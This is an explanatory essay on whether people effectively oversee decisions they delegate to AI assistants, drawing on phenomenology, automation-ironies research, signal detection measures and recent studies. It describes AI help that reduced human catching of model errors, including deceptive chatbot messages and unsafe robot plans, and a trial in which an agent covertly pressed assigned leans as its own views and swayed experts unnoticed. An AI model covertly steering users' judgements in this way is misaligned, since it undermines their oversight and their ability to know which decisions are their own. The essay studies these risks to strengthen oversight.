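# Whether people keep effective oversight of decisions they delegate to AI assistants

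## What overseeing a delegated decision involves, and how a tool drops out of notice

An AI assistant is a program that carries out work a person describes in ordinary language. Today, it is almost always built on a large language model. Early chatbots answered one question at a time, but current assistants, which their makers often call agents, plan a task, search for material, run code, operate other software and return a finished product, sometimes hours later. Every such task involves choices the person didn't specify. A delegated decision is a choice the assistant makes, or in effect settles through its advice, within work a person has given it. Oversight of these decisions is effective if it finds and corrects the bad ones. A person can approve every step and feel fully in charge but still miss bad decisions.

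Take an analyst at a company that sells meal kits by subscription. She asks an agent for a report on why cancellations rose this year. An hour later she has twelve tidy pages, and somewhere on the way the agent has settled all of this:

- whether a customer who paused a subscription counts as having cancelled
- which months to compare with which
- what to do with several hundred records that have no cancellation date (it dropped them)
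- which of two company databases to believe where they disagree
- whether to blame the price rise in March or the late deliveries that began the same month
- whether to save the cleaned data over the shared file

She made none of these choices explicitly. Some of them have a right answer. For example, dropping the records was a mistake if the dates only looked missing because the agent misread their format. How much to blame on price and how much on the deliveries may be a judgement call, a decision with more than one defensible answer.

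Suppose the agent counted paused subscriptions as cancellations. To oversee that decision, the analyst first has to know that one was made, which is easy to miss because a percentage in a table looks like a fact. She also has to know who or what made it, since she will probably leave the definition alone if she thinks it is company policy. (Researchers have studied whether expert analysts can tell their own judgements from the assistant's in a randomised trial.) She has to understand the reasons for the decision and know enough about the business to judge them, for instance that most paused customers come back. Finally, she needs the power to reverse it, which she no longer has if the board read the report this morning. If she lacks any one of these five things, the decision can stand, but not knowing that it was made does the most damage, because she then has no reason to ask who made it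 or why.

### Phenomenological transparency

Habit erodes that knowledge, in a way that philosophers described long before AI assistants existed. Martin Heidegger used the example of a hammer in *Being and Time* (1927). *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand* (Dotov, Nie and Chemero, 2010) lays out the three ways in which, on his account, a carpenter can encounter it. While the work goes well, the hammer is "ready-to-hand", and the carpenter attends to the thing under construction with no explicit awareness of the hammer's size or shape. When the hammer turns out to be too heavy for the job, it becomes "unready-to-hand", still in use but now an obstacle the carpenter has to attend to. When the carpenter stops and considers it as an object with a certain weight and colour, it is "present-at-hand".

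When tool use goes well, a practiced user stops noticing the tool while using it, which is called phenomenological transparency. *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* (Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, 2024) discusses Maurice Merleau-Ponty's example of a blind person's cane alongside Heidegger's example. A skilled user encounters the street through the cane and hardly notices the cane itself.

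Designers turned this description into a goal. In 1991 Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre, proposed making computers so much a part of daily life that people would use them without thinking about them. Heersmink and colleagues recount that Donald Norman asked designers to fit the tool to the task so closely that it feels like an extension of the person, which is clearly good advice for a text editor.

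The word "transparent" has a second, nearly opposite use in discussions of AI, where it describes a system whose workings people can inspect. A system can have either property without the other. Heersmink and colleagues describe ChatGPT and Google's Bard as effortless to use, even though nobody outside the companies knows what data went into them. A broken machine with its cover off can be inspected but is obtrusive. An assistant can also show a full trace, meaning a record of its plans, steps, reasons and sources, to a user who stopped opening it weeks ago. From here on, "open to inspection" refers to the second sense.

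### The computer-mouse experiment

Until Dotov, Nie and Chemero looked for the shift from ready-to-hand to unready-to-hand in a laboratory, Heidegger's account rested on readers recognising their own experience in it. Students used a computer mouse to play a game rather like herding a sheep. A dot on the screen fled from the pointer, and the player had to keep it near the centre of a pen while counting backwards by threes out loud. About thirty seconds into the one-minute trial, the pointer jumped around its correct position for a few seconds, and then the mouse worked normally again. The researchers had tuned the fault in pilot trials to make the game hard but not impossible.

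The first experiment measured the hand movements of six participants, according to the follow-up by Nie, Dotov and Chemero (2011), *Readiness-to-hand, extended cognition, and multifractality*. Each played six trials with an infrared marker on one finger. The researchers summed the hand's side-to-side accelerations into a running total, cut that total into blocks of *n* samples, subtracted the best-fitting straight line from each block, and computed the typical size of what remained, *F*(*n*). Repeating this for different block lengths gives *F*(*n*) ∝ *n*^α. An α of 0.5 means that fluctuations at one moment carry no information about later ones (white noise). Values above 0.5 mean that fluctuations correlate over long stretches, and 1 is ideal "pink" or 1/*f* noise, which the researchers took as a sign that hand and mouse were working as a single system. During the fault, α dropped until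 it was only just distinguishable from 0.5, and it recovered afterwards.

The second experiment tested whether a faulty mouse draws the player's attention. Thirteen students at another college each played one trial with a six-second fault, and the researchers tallied how many numbers each player spoke in every six-second stretch. Attention is limited, so players who suddenly had to attend to the mouse should have had less left for counting. Counting slowed sharply during the fault and returned to its earlier rate once the mouse worked normally again.

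This evidence is suggestive but thin. The analysis excluded four of the thirteen players, two because they let the dot escape and two because they forgot to start counting again. The study did not measure attention to the mouse itself, and the researchers concede that other explanations of the slower counting are possible. An obvious one is that the game got harder, which would slow a player's counting even if they never thought about the mouse. Nie and colleagues also accept that 1/*f* noise can come from systems whose parts work separately, so they reanalysed the same movement recordings for multifractality, which is roughly the spread of scaling exponents. The first analysis had estimated a single exponent. The spread narrowed during the fault, from 0.236 to 0.202, but stayed narrow (0.199) after the mouse recovered, even though the first measure had shown the players recovering at once.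 The researchers had not predicted this and attributed it to how taxing the game was.

Later studies are larger but do not close the gap. In *Tool Embodiment Is Reflected in Movement Multifractal Nonlinearity*, Pratviel, Deschodt-Arsac and colleagues (2022) had 74 students play a herding game with either a mouse or a bare hand. They found the multifractal pattern in nearly every recording, more strongly with the mouse, and read it as evidence that the tool had become part of the system. They did not measure attention. A follow-up more relevant to oversight, *Cognitive and movement measures reflect the transition to presence-at-hand* by Dotov, Nie and colleagues (2017), used a stronger fault. Players steered worse and afterwards remembered more features irrelevant to the task. Breakdown seems to make people notice things they would otherwise have overlooked.

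All of these faults were obvious, though, and nobody in this line of work tested whether an absorbed player misses a subtle one, such as a game that keeps the wrong score. The experiments support the claim that a failing tool takes up attention. They don't show that people miss the mistakes of a tool that works smoothly, which is the claim that matters for the analyst. Her agent's definition of a cancellation is a silent defect, an error that sets off no alarm and passes the checks provided, so only her own scrutiny can reveal it. A bad hammer in Heidegger's workshop is obvious to the person using it, but a report built on a bad definition reads as well as one built on a good definition.

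### Whether a tool that decides should disappear

The most influential defence of tools that blend into thinking comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that a mind can extend beyond the skull. Their parity principle, which *Extended active inference* quotes, holds that if something in the world does a job we would readily call thinking if it were done in the head, then it is part of the thinking. Their best-known case is a man with failing memory who relies on a notebook. The essay *Reclaim your extended mind* reprints their four conditions for counting the notebook as part of his mind: he rarely acts without consulting it where it is relevant, he can easily get at its contents, he "automatically endorses" what he finds there, and he consciously endorsed it at some point in the past. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, Clark (2025) applies this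 outlook to current systems. He argues that it is basic human nature to build hybrid thinking systems out of brains and other resources, and that recognising this changes how we see both the threats and the promises of AI. According to a podcast episode about the article, *Extending minds with generative AI*, he also calls for "extended cognitive hygiene" rather than blind trust.

An assistant in daily use can meet the first three conditions, but it is hard to see how it meets the fourth. The notebook's owner accepted its contents when writing them down, whereas the analyst has never endorsed the treatment of paused subscriptions that the agent came up with an hour ago. Clark and Chalmers thought the fourth condition was open to argument, but it is the one that matters for oversight, because endorsing information automatically is fairly safe if you checked it when it went in. In *Generative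 midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coin the word "midtended" for this kind of creation, which lies between what a person intended and what an extension of the person produced.

Michael Wheeler, a philosopher at the University of Stirling, draws the opposite lesson for design. As Heersmink and colleagues report his argument, people do not reflect on the information that a transparent AI system gives them, so they miss its inaccuracies and biases. Wheeler's *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines* distinguishes autonomous AI, which normally runs without a user, from smart machines, which are closely coupled with one. The analyst's agent has features of both. It works alone for an hour, so she cannot sense a problem as she would feel a tool's handle slipping, and then its conclusions go straight into her own thinking.

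Heersmink and colleagues argue that language models in particular produce a conversational flow in which some users trust them more than they should. The familiar chat window recedes from attention, the sentences are easy to understand, and the program answers in the first person, as a knowledgeable person would. They want developers to deliberately reduce phenomenological transparency by having chatbots cite sources and show confidence levels, and they acknowledge that this will disrupt the flow. Their argument is conceptual, illustrated mostly with their own exchanges with 2023 chatbots, and they did not measure whether users in this flow miss more errors.

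Clark's thesis concerns what counts as part of a mind, while Wheeler's and Heersmink's concerns what to build. They conflict only if a tool has to be transparent to count as part of a mind. *The Over-Extended Mind?* attributes this requirement to proponents of extended cognition, but Smart, Andrada and Clowes reject it in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*. If they are right, a developer can make an assistant's decisions stand out without making the assistant any less a part of its user's thinking. If they are wrong, little changes for the analyst. People double-check their own memory before they leave for the airport without thinking of it as any less their own. The case for making consequential decisions conspicuous doesn't depend on settling where minds end.

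### Bainbridge's ironies, automation bias and complacency

Engineers had encountered the practical problem separately. In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) criticised the usual division of labour, in which the machine does the work and a person watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. Bainbridge defines an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what is expected. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, describe it as a solution that makes the problem bigger.

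Bainbridge argues that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, leaving operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. One is taking over in a crisis, when the operator needs more skill than usual. But skill fades without use, and a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. The other task is monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a source for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Bainbridge adds that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time, so the machine's good performance undermines the check on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

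Bainbridge's most serious irony applies to AI assistants almost word for word. The company installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, and now asks the operator to confirm that it is deciding well. The computer weighs more factors than a person can follow, and does so faster, so the person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. People whose judgement was not good enough to make the decisions have no clear basis for accepting or rejecting them, and Bainbridge calls this monitoring an impossible task. If people must monitor the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace back to the point of disagreement. Automatic control can also "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until it can no longer be controlled, so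 Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

Not all of this applies to the analyst. She isn't staring at a dial, so the half-hour limit has little bearing on her. She can check a finished report at her own pace, which eases the problem of speed, but checking adds to her work. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their load. Still, Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation*, a later review that borrows the title, credits Bainbridge with foreseeing problems that later caused incidents and accidents, and judges the ironies unresolved.

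Human oversight can fail through automation bias or complacency. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. The analyst shows it if she blames the price rise because the agent did, without opening the delivery data. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. The analyst is complacent if she used to check five figures in every report and now checks none, although the agent errs as often as before and the reports go to the board. Rare checking alone does not prove complacency, because someone who seldom checks a very reliable assistant on trivial work may be checking enough.

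Either failing can occur while a person is paying attention to the assistant. Someone can be keenly aware of it, admire it and still follow it into a mistake. People can also catch an error without thinking about the assistant at all. Heersmink and colleagues report that in March 2023 ChatGPT told one of them that Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa in 1815. A reader who knows that Leonardo died in 1519 will notice the error however absorbed they are, but without that knowledge even a reader who gives the chatbot full attention can believe it. Evidence that people notice the assistant therefore doesn't show whether they catch its errors, and anyone who studies oversight has to examine the two separately.

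## Deciding what to measure

Someone who wants to know whether the analyst still oversees her agent could ask her how carefully she checked the report, watch what she did with it, or find out whether the bad definition of a cancellation reached the board. The answers can disagree. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured all three in an experiment in which 36 people wrote short Python programs with a coding agent:

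- *Perceived oversight* is the person's own view of how carefully and successfully they checked. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the program met every requirement, and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions.
- *Behavioural oversight* is what the person visibly does to get evidence beyond the agent's first output, such as reading the code, going back to the requirements, running the program on new inputs or questioning the agent.
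- *Effective oversight* is whether the person found and fixed the defect that the researchers had planted.

Ratings are easy enough to collect after every task at work. But confidence ratings were nearly useless as a warning, since participants who missed a silent defect mostly stayed confident that the program was right. Thoroughness ratings were more useful, but only when the researchers compared each person's ratings with one another. If an analyst rated her thoroughness 3 yesterday and 5 today, she probably did check more today, but her 5 and a colleague's 3 are little evidence that she checked more than the colleague. A company survey in which most staff say they review AI output carefully therefore measures how staff feel about their reviewing.

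Records of behaviour don't depend on people's opinions of themselves, but they show activity, which may not involve any evaluation. One of the 12 regular AI users the researchers interviewed before the experiment said that even a long exchange with an AI could be mindless if the user mostly said "yes", "no" and "this did not work, fix this". The analyst could rerun her agent's query three times and get the same wrong percentage each time, and she may be thinking hardest when the log shows no activity. To separate useful checks from busywork, Dissanayake and colleagues had to go through participants' messages and test runs and judge whether they could have exposed the planted defect. Logs are more reliable for showing that a particular check didn't happen, such as when nobody opened the query behind the cancellation figure before the report went out.

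Only a measure of effective oversight, meaning whether the analyst caught the agent's bad decisions, can show whether the board got a bad number. It is also the hardest measure to collect, because someone has to know which decisions were bad. A yes-or-no result doesn't explain why the analyst missed a bad decision. She may never have looked, looked in the wrong place, or misread the evidence on her screen. Ratings and logs help explain misses, as long as nobody reports them as evidence that the analyst caught a bad decision.

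### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

A study can measure effective oversight over many decisions by the catch rate, the share of the assistant's errors that the person detects and corrects. A reviewer can catch every error by rejecting everything, but this makes the assistant pointless because someone then has to redo all of its good work. So the study also needs to measure the false-alarm rate, the share of the assistant's correct decisions that the person rejects.

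*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a nearly pure case of this, though with AI models as the reviewers. Five models audited restaurant recommendations, some correct and some violating one of the user's criteria, and always had the evidence in view. Together they caught over 99% of the bad recommendations, regardless of how much of the recommending assistant's trace they were shown. But as the traces grew more detailed, one reviewer went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%, which a measure of catches alone would not have shown.

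Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, separates a reviewer's skill from their suspicion. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe a person who gets some impression of each case and says yes if that impression is strong enough. Here the impression is of how wrong a decision looks. Bad decisions look worse on average, but some good ones look worse than some bad ones, and the reviewer has to pick a cut-off and reject whatever lies beyond it. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average good and the average bad decision in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the distance of the cut-off from the neutral point midway between them. With *H* for the catch rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate:

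*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A *d′* of 0 means the reviewer can't tell good decisions from bad, and a negative *c* means they tend to reject.

In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, *H* is 0.9332 and *F* is 0.3085. That makes *z*(*H*) 1.5 and *z*(*F*) −0.5, so *d′* is 2 and *c* is −0.5. Other reviewers could be exactly as sensitive and put the cut-off elsewhere. Suppose that several people each review the same 200 decisions by the analyst's agent, of which 20 are bad:

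| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* | *c* | Bad decisions caught (of 20) | Good decisions rejected (of 180) | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 | 19 | 56 | 72% |
| Neutral | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 17 | 29 | 84% |
| Trusting | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 | 14 | 12 | 91% |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | – | – | 0 | 0 | 90% |

The trusting reviewer misses six of the 20 bad decisions but still has the highest overall accuracy. A reviewer who approves everything unread comes a close second. When errors are rare, overall accuracy depends mostly on leaving the assistant's correct decisions unchanged.

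Which cut-off is best depends on the stakes. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, who design job tests that candidates take with an AI assistant, give a formula for it. In simplified form, the reviewer should reject a decision when what they see is at least *β*\* times as likely to come from a bad decision as from a good one, where

*β*\* = (chance of a good decision ÷ chance of a bad one) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

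If one decision in ten is bad, the suspicious reviewer's cut-off is ideal when a miss is about 24 times as serious as a false alarm, the neutral reviewer's when it is 9 times as serious, and the trusting reviewer's when it is about 3 times as serious. Peh and colleagues add that a test that counts only the errors caught favors suspicious reviewers, so they include surprising but true statements alongside the errors.

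Separating the two quantities also helps in choosing a remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because their criterion changes. If the analyst's catch rate and false alarms both fall over six months, she may see problems as well as ever but need more convincing before she objects. A reminder of the stakes might be enough. If her catch rate falls but her false alarms don't, she has become worse at telling good decisions from bad, and a reminder probably won't help. The cause may be the interface rather than the analyst. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes whether the cues to a problem are accessible from whether the person can detect them. An interface that makes the definition of a cancellation hard to find will lower anyone's sensitivity.

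*d′* is independent of the cut-off only if reviewers' impressions of good and bad decisions both follow normal curves with the same spread. To test this, researchers have to ask reviewers how sure they are, because yes-or-no answers aren't enough. Small tests cause another problem, because a catch rate of 0% or 100% makes *z* infinite. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction that adds half a catch to the number of catches and one to the number of errors, so someone who catches four errors out of four scores 4.5/5, or 0.9. This keeps *z* finite, but a test with only four errors still gives a very imprecise estimate of anyone's true catch rate.

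More fundamentally, a catch rate requires agreement on what counts as an error. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) extends signal detection from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, and points out that this requires choosing a standard of fairness first. Judgement calls need a standard too. Until someone decides how much of the cancellations to blame on price, nobody can calculate the analyst's catch rate for that decision.

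### A steady average that hides lost corrections

Even when an assistant errs often, overall accuracy may not show how oversight has changed. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items with reference answers. Many items resemble the work of overseeing an AI, such as deciding whether a household robot should carry out a plan or whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive. For each item, three raters worked without help, three with one kind of AI help, and three with another. The researchers took the most common answer in each group of three.

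One kind of help listed up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order, with a short rationale for each. In the other, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers it had rated likely to be right, and left the rest to the rater.

The help seems to have made little difference to overall accuracy, which was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with listed answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, raters were right 36.7% of the time without help and only 20.6% with listed answers. On Gemini's errors, the figures were 36.2% without help and 21.8% with subtasks.

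To see how the average stayed put, let *a* be the share of items the model gets right, *q*₁ the raters' accuracy on those items and *q*₀ their accuracy on the items it gets wrong. Then

overall accuracy = *a*·*q*₁ + (1 − *a*)·*q*₀

Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of items. For raters without help, *q*₁ works out at about 0.762:

0.653 × 0.762 + 0.347 × 0.367 ≈ 0.625

With listed answers, *q*₁ was higher, at about 0.835, and *q*₀ was much lower:

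0.653 × 0.835 + 0.347 × 0.206 ≈ 0.617

Raters with listed answers did better where Sonnet was right and worse where it was wrong, so their overall performance barely changed. But Sonnet and the raters were both wrong on 22.0% of items when the raters had no help and 27.6% when they did.

A better model would make the average more misleading. Suppose a model were right on 95% of items and *q*₁ and *q*₀ stayed the same, though nobody has tested whether they would. Overall accuracy would rise from about 74% without help to about 80% with listed answers, but uncaught errors would also rise, from about 3.2% to about 4.0% of items. With these values, the help improves average accuracy whenever the model is right more than about 69% of the time, so a developer who tracked only the average would ship the listed answers. But raters who are right 80% of the time can improve on a model that is right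 95% of the time only by catching its errors, and they would catch fewer with the listed answers.

Shi and colleagues tested whether a list of alternatives helps people recognise that the leading answer is wrong, and found that it seldom did. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one 11% of the time on the deception items and 16% of the time on items about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Raters never saw Sonnet's ranking, so they weren't just taking its top answer. In one deception item, a chatbot gave an answer about eating disorders that presumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three raters without help recognised the deception. The list included a tentative description of the deception and a flat statement that the chatbot had been truthful,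 and two of the three raters who saw it called the message honest.

The robot plans show the same pattern. Raters correctly identified 89.7% of unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with listed answers and 84.9% with subtasks, but those with help wrongly flagged fewer safe plans.

Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to who should oversee. On seven of the eight datasets, raters without help corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, even though Gemini was more accurate overall. If someone could always tell whether to take Sonnet's answer or the raters', the pair would reach 78.0% accuracy. The researchers tried many rules for choosing between the model and the raters, mostly based on confidence, but even the best rule for each setup averaged 0.3 points below using the better of the two throughout.

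The study can't establish that the help caused the lost corrections. The researchers ran the conditions as separate online studies and have no record of random assignment, so different kinds of people may have ended up in each. Only 11 people judged the robot plans without help, compared with 43 who had subtasks. The "model" answers in these figures also come from Sonnet or Gemini working alone, and may differ from the advice a rater saw. On two datasets, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when helping raters. This may explain part of a 26.3-point gap between listed answers and no help on one set of factual questions. Finally, *q*₀ is not quite a catch rate, because raters without help never saw an answer to correct.

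Shi and colleagues also describe two mistakes they made that anyone comparing groups could repeat. At first, they had about seven ratings per factual question without help and about three with it. Seven people voting are right more often than three, and this difference alone reversed the apparent effect of the help. On another dataset, their software discarded 25.8% of the ratings made without help, without warning, because of how people had typed them, but almost none of the ratings made with subtasks. This accounted for most of the apparent advantage of subtasks on that dataset.

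### When checking less is reasonable

A missed error is a failure of oversight only if looking for it was worth the trouble. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treated overreliance as a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right. The people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described doing this. They examined high-value work and let low-stakes output through. As a rule, a check is worth making if

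chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss if it stands > cost of checking

Suppose the analyst's agent gets the definition of a cancellation wrong in 5% of its board reports. Opening the query and comparing it with company policy would catch the error 60% of the time, and a board that acted on the wrong figure would lose $20,000. The check saves 0.05 × 0.6 × $20,000 = $600 on average. It takes half an hour, which costs perhaps $30, so she should do it.

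The agent also writes a weekly summary that two colleagues skim. Suppose 2% of the summaries contain a wrong figure, a five-minute check would find it 80% of the time, and missing it causes confusion that costs $50. The check then saves an average of 80 cents and costs $5, so it is sensible for her to stop checking the summaries, even though her catch rate on them will then be zero.

The chance of catching the error is the easiest part of the rule to forget. If she only rereads the board report to see whether anything looks odd, she might spot the bad definition 2% of the time. That makes the half-hour worth $20, less than it costs. She would be right to skip that check, but she should replace it with a better one. A full calculation would also subtract the cost of each check's false alarms, such as an afternoon spent replacing a correct definition.

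One of the summaries the analyst doesn't read will eventually contain an error. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) distinguishes outcome-graded from strategy-graded reliance. The analyst shouldn't have relied on the agent if her reliance is graded by outcome, but she did nothing wrong if it is graded by strategy. A study that counts only missed errors is grading by outcome, which is fair if the participants had good reason to check but unfair if nothing was at stake.

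The rule also implies that a catch rate can fall for good reasons. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models a worker who spends less time checking as the AI's error rate falls, and who should stop only once that rate is below a threshold. Above the threshold, if the worker judges the error rate correctly, the share of all work that contains an uncaught error stays the same as the AI improves. If that share is 1%, the worker's catch rate falls from 90% to 50% when the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, but the people who receive the work are no worse off. This result depends on how checking time translates into errors found, and it fails under some alternative assumptions. Even so, anyone who tracks oversight as an assistant improves should report uncaught errors per piece of work alongside the catch rate.

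Different models can set different standards for how much checking is enough. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* sets out the best way for people in a flight simulator to divide their attention when one of their tasks is automated. In that setting, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Anyone who calls an operator complacent therefore has to say how much checking would have been enough, and why.

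Even if the analyst accepts the rule, she may miscalculate. She spends the half-hour checking, but the company would lose the $20,000, so skipping the check can make sense to her and not to her employer. She also has to guess the error rate, which is hard because a report with a hidden defect looks like a good one. She can learn little about how often the definition was wrong from twenty reports that seemed fine, and once she stops checking she learns nothing more. She could find out whether 5% is anywhere near right by thoroughly checking a few reports picked at random.

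## Testing whether people know which judgements came from the assistant

Judgement calls have no answer key, so we can't measure a catch rate for them, even by planting errors. Yet when the meal-kit analyst's agent blames the price rise for the cancellations, it may have decided the question for her. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin note in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026) that research on overreliance mostly leaves such cases out, because it counts how often people accept wrong advice or reject right advice.

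Their alternative is to find out whether people would have chosen differently if the agent had favoured the other option. Nobody can know that for one analyst's decision, since she gets only one agent's advice. But researchers can estimate it for a group by randomising which option the agent favours (its "lean").

### Estimating influence from a coin flip

Suppose 100 analysts study the cancellations, each with an agent, and 70 of them end up agreeing with it. The agent may have influenced them, or they may have reached the same view on their own. Watching more people use the same agent wouldn't settle this, because an ordinary agent leans the same way almost every time. When the researchers gave their agent no lean, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report on the trial.

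Now suppose that a coin flip sets each agent's lean. Of the 50 analysts whose agent leans towards price, 45 blame price. Of the 50 whose agent leans towards deliveries, 25 blame price. The coin had nothing to do with the analysts' own opinions, so roughly as many people in each group would have blamed price unaided. The gap of 90% − 50% = 40 percentage points therefore estimates what the lean did. If *p*₁ is the share choosing an option when the agent leans towards it, and *p*₂ is the share choosing that same option when the agent leans away from it, then

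effect of the lean = *p*₁ − *p*₂

When the coin splits people evenly, the rate of agreement with the agent contains the same information:

agreement = ½·*p*₁ + ½·(1 − *p*₂) = ½ + ½·(effect of the lean)

If the lean has no effect, agreement is 50% even when nearly everyone prefers the same option, because half of the agents argue against that option. In the example, an effect of 40 points gives 70% agreement.

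Agreement therefore makes the agent look more influential than it is. If nobody picks an option just to defy the agent, its lean changed the choices of about 40 analysts in the example. The other 60 would have chosen the same way regardless, and about half of them happened to get an agent that agreed. If some analysts do defy the agent, they offset some of those who follow it, so the lean affected more than 40 people.

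### Four decisions about a farm programme

The trial had 50 participants who practised causal inference, the methods analysts use to estimate what a programme or treatment changed. All had passed a test of the subject, according to the fullest news account, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). KIberblick reports that just under a third had at most two years' experience in analysis.

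Each participant played the lead analyst for Greenfields, an invented farming cooperative. About 40% of its members had signed up for an optional advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to roll it out to everyone or discontinue it. The threshold was a productivity increase of about 3–4%, but the board hadn't defined productivity. Participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and delivered an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

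On the way they had to make four decisions, each with two defensible options. The last column below applies the formula to the agreement rates that 新智元 reports, so it is approximate:

| Decision | Options | Chose the agent's side | Effect of the lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% | 84 points |
| How to weight the farms | All equally, or by production | 90% | 80 points |
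| How to compare them | Difference-in-differences, or an adjusted comparison of levels | 82% | 64 points |
| Which farms to assess | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | 81% | 62 points |

Difference-in-differences compares the change in the enrolled farms after joining with the change in the other farms over the same period. The alternative compares the two groups directly and adjusts for known differences between them.

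A separate coin flip set the agent's lean on each of these decisions and on the recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to treat the leans as its own views, raise each one when the analysis reached the relevant point and make the best case for it that the data allowed. It was told not to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. The participants knew nothing about the leans.

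Over the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time. The formula gives 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72, which matches the reported effect of 72 points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). Assuming again that nobody was defying the agent, the coin determined the choice in about 72% of decisions. In the remaining 28%, the participant would have chosen the same option whichever side the agent took, and the agent happened to favour that option half of the time.

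Having an opinion beforehand did little to stop participants from being swayed by the agent. In 38 cases, a participant took a side before the agent gave its view on that decision. They switched sides 60% of the time if the agent then disagreed and 6% of the time if it agreed, an estimated effect of 53 points (*p* < 0.001). The comparison is fair because participants chose before they knew the agent's view, but 38 cases are too few to measure the effect's size precisely.

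The agent's direct influence on the recommendation is less certain. When it leaned towards rolling out the service, 54% of participants recommended that, compared with 36% when it leaned the other way. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 points, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (*p* = 0.069). Each group had about 25 people, so the gap amounts to four or five people. The trial also did not establish whether the agent's lean led people to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate (23 points, *p* = 0.110).

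By that stage, though, there was less left to decide. Each of the four earlier choices could move the estimate by several percentage points, as much as the board's whole threshold. If the service had raised yield per hectare by 5% but yield per dollar of costs by only 2%, for example, the choice of measure would almost have settled the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the leans on the four analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst who delegates the method but reserves the conclusion for herself may therefore have little influence over what is recommended.

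### The reasons people gave afterwards

A survey after the task asked participants why they had picked each option over its alternative, without letting them look back at their conversation with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. But 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. When asked whose recommendation it was, 52% rated it as more their own than the agent's, including 35% who called it mostly or entirely their own.

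The survey answers don't establish that the agent planted ideas in people's minds, though some of the press coverage treated them as proof. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, wrote that participants were passing off Claude's analysis as their own, apparently without realising it. But the survey asked for reasons, and someone convinced by a good argument will naturally answer with that argument. A doctor explaining why she prescribes a drug describes what it does, not who told her about it. Participants probably also knew some of the arguments already. Textbooks explain that difference-in-differences removes fixed differences between farms, so an analyst who writes this needn't have got it from the agent. To know how much of the 77% came from the agent, one would need to know how often analysts give the same arguments after working alone.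 Coincidence is a poor explanation for the nearly verbatim answers, however.

The ownership ratings are also easy to overinterpret. Almost half of the participants did not rate the recommendation as more their own. Those who did weren't obviously wrong, because the recommendation was the one decision on which the trial found no clear direct effect.

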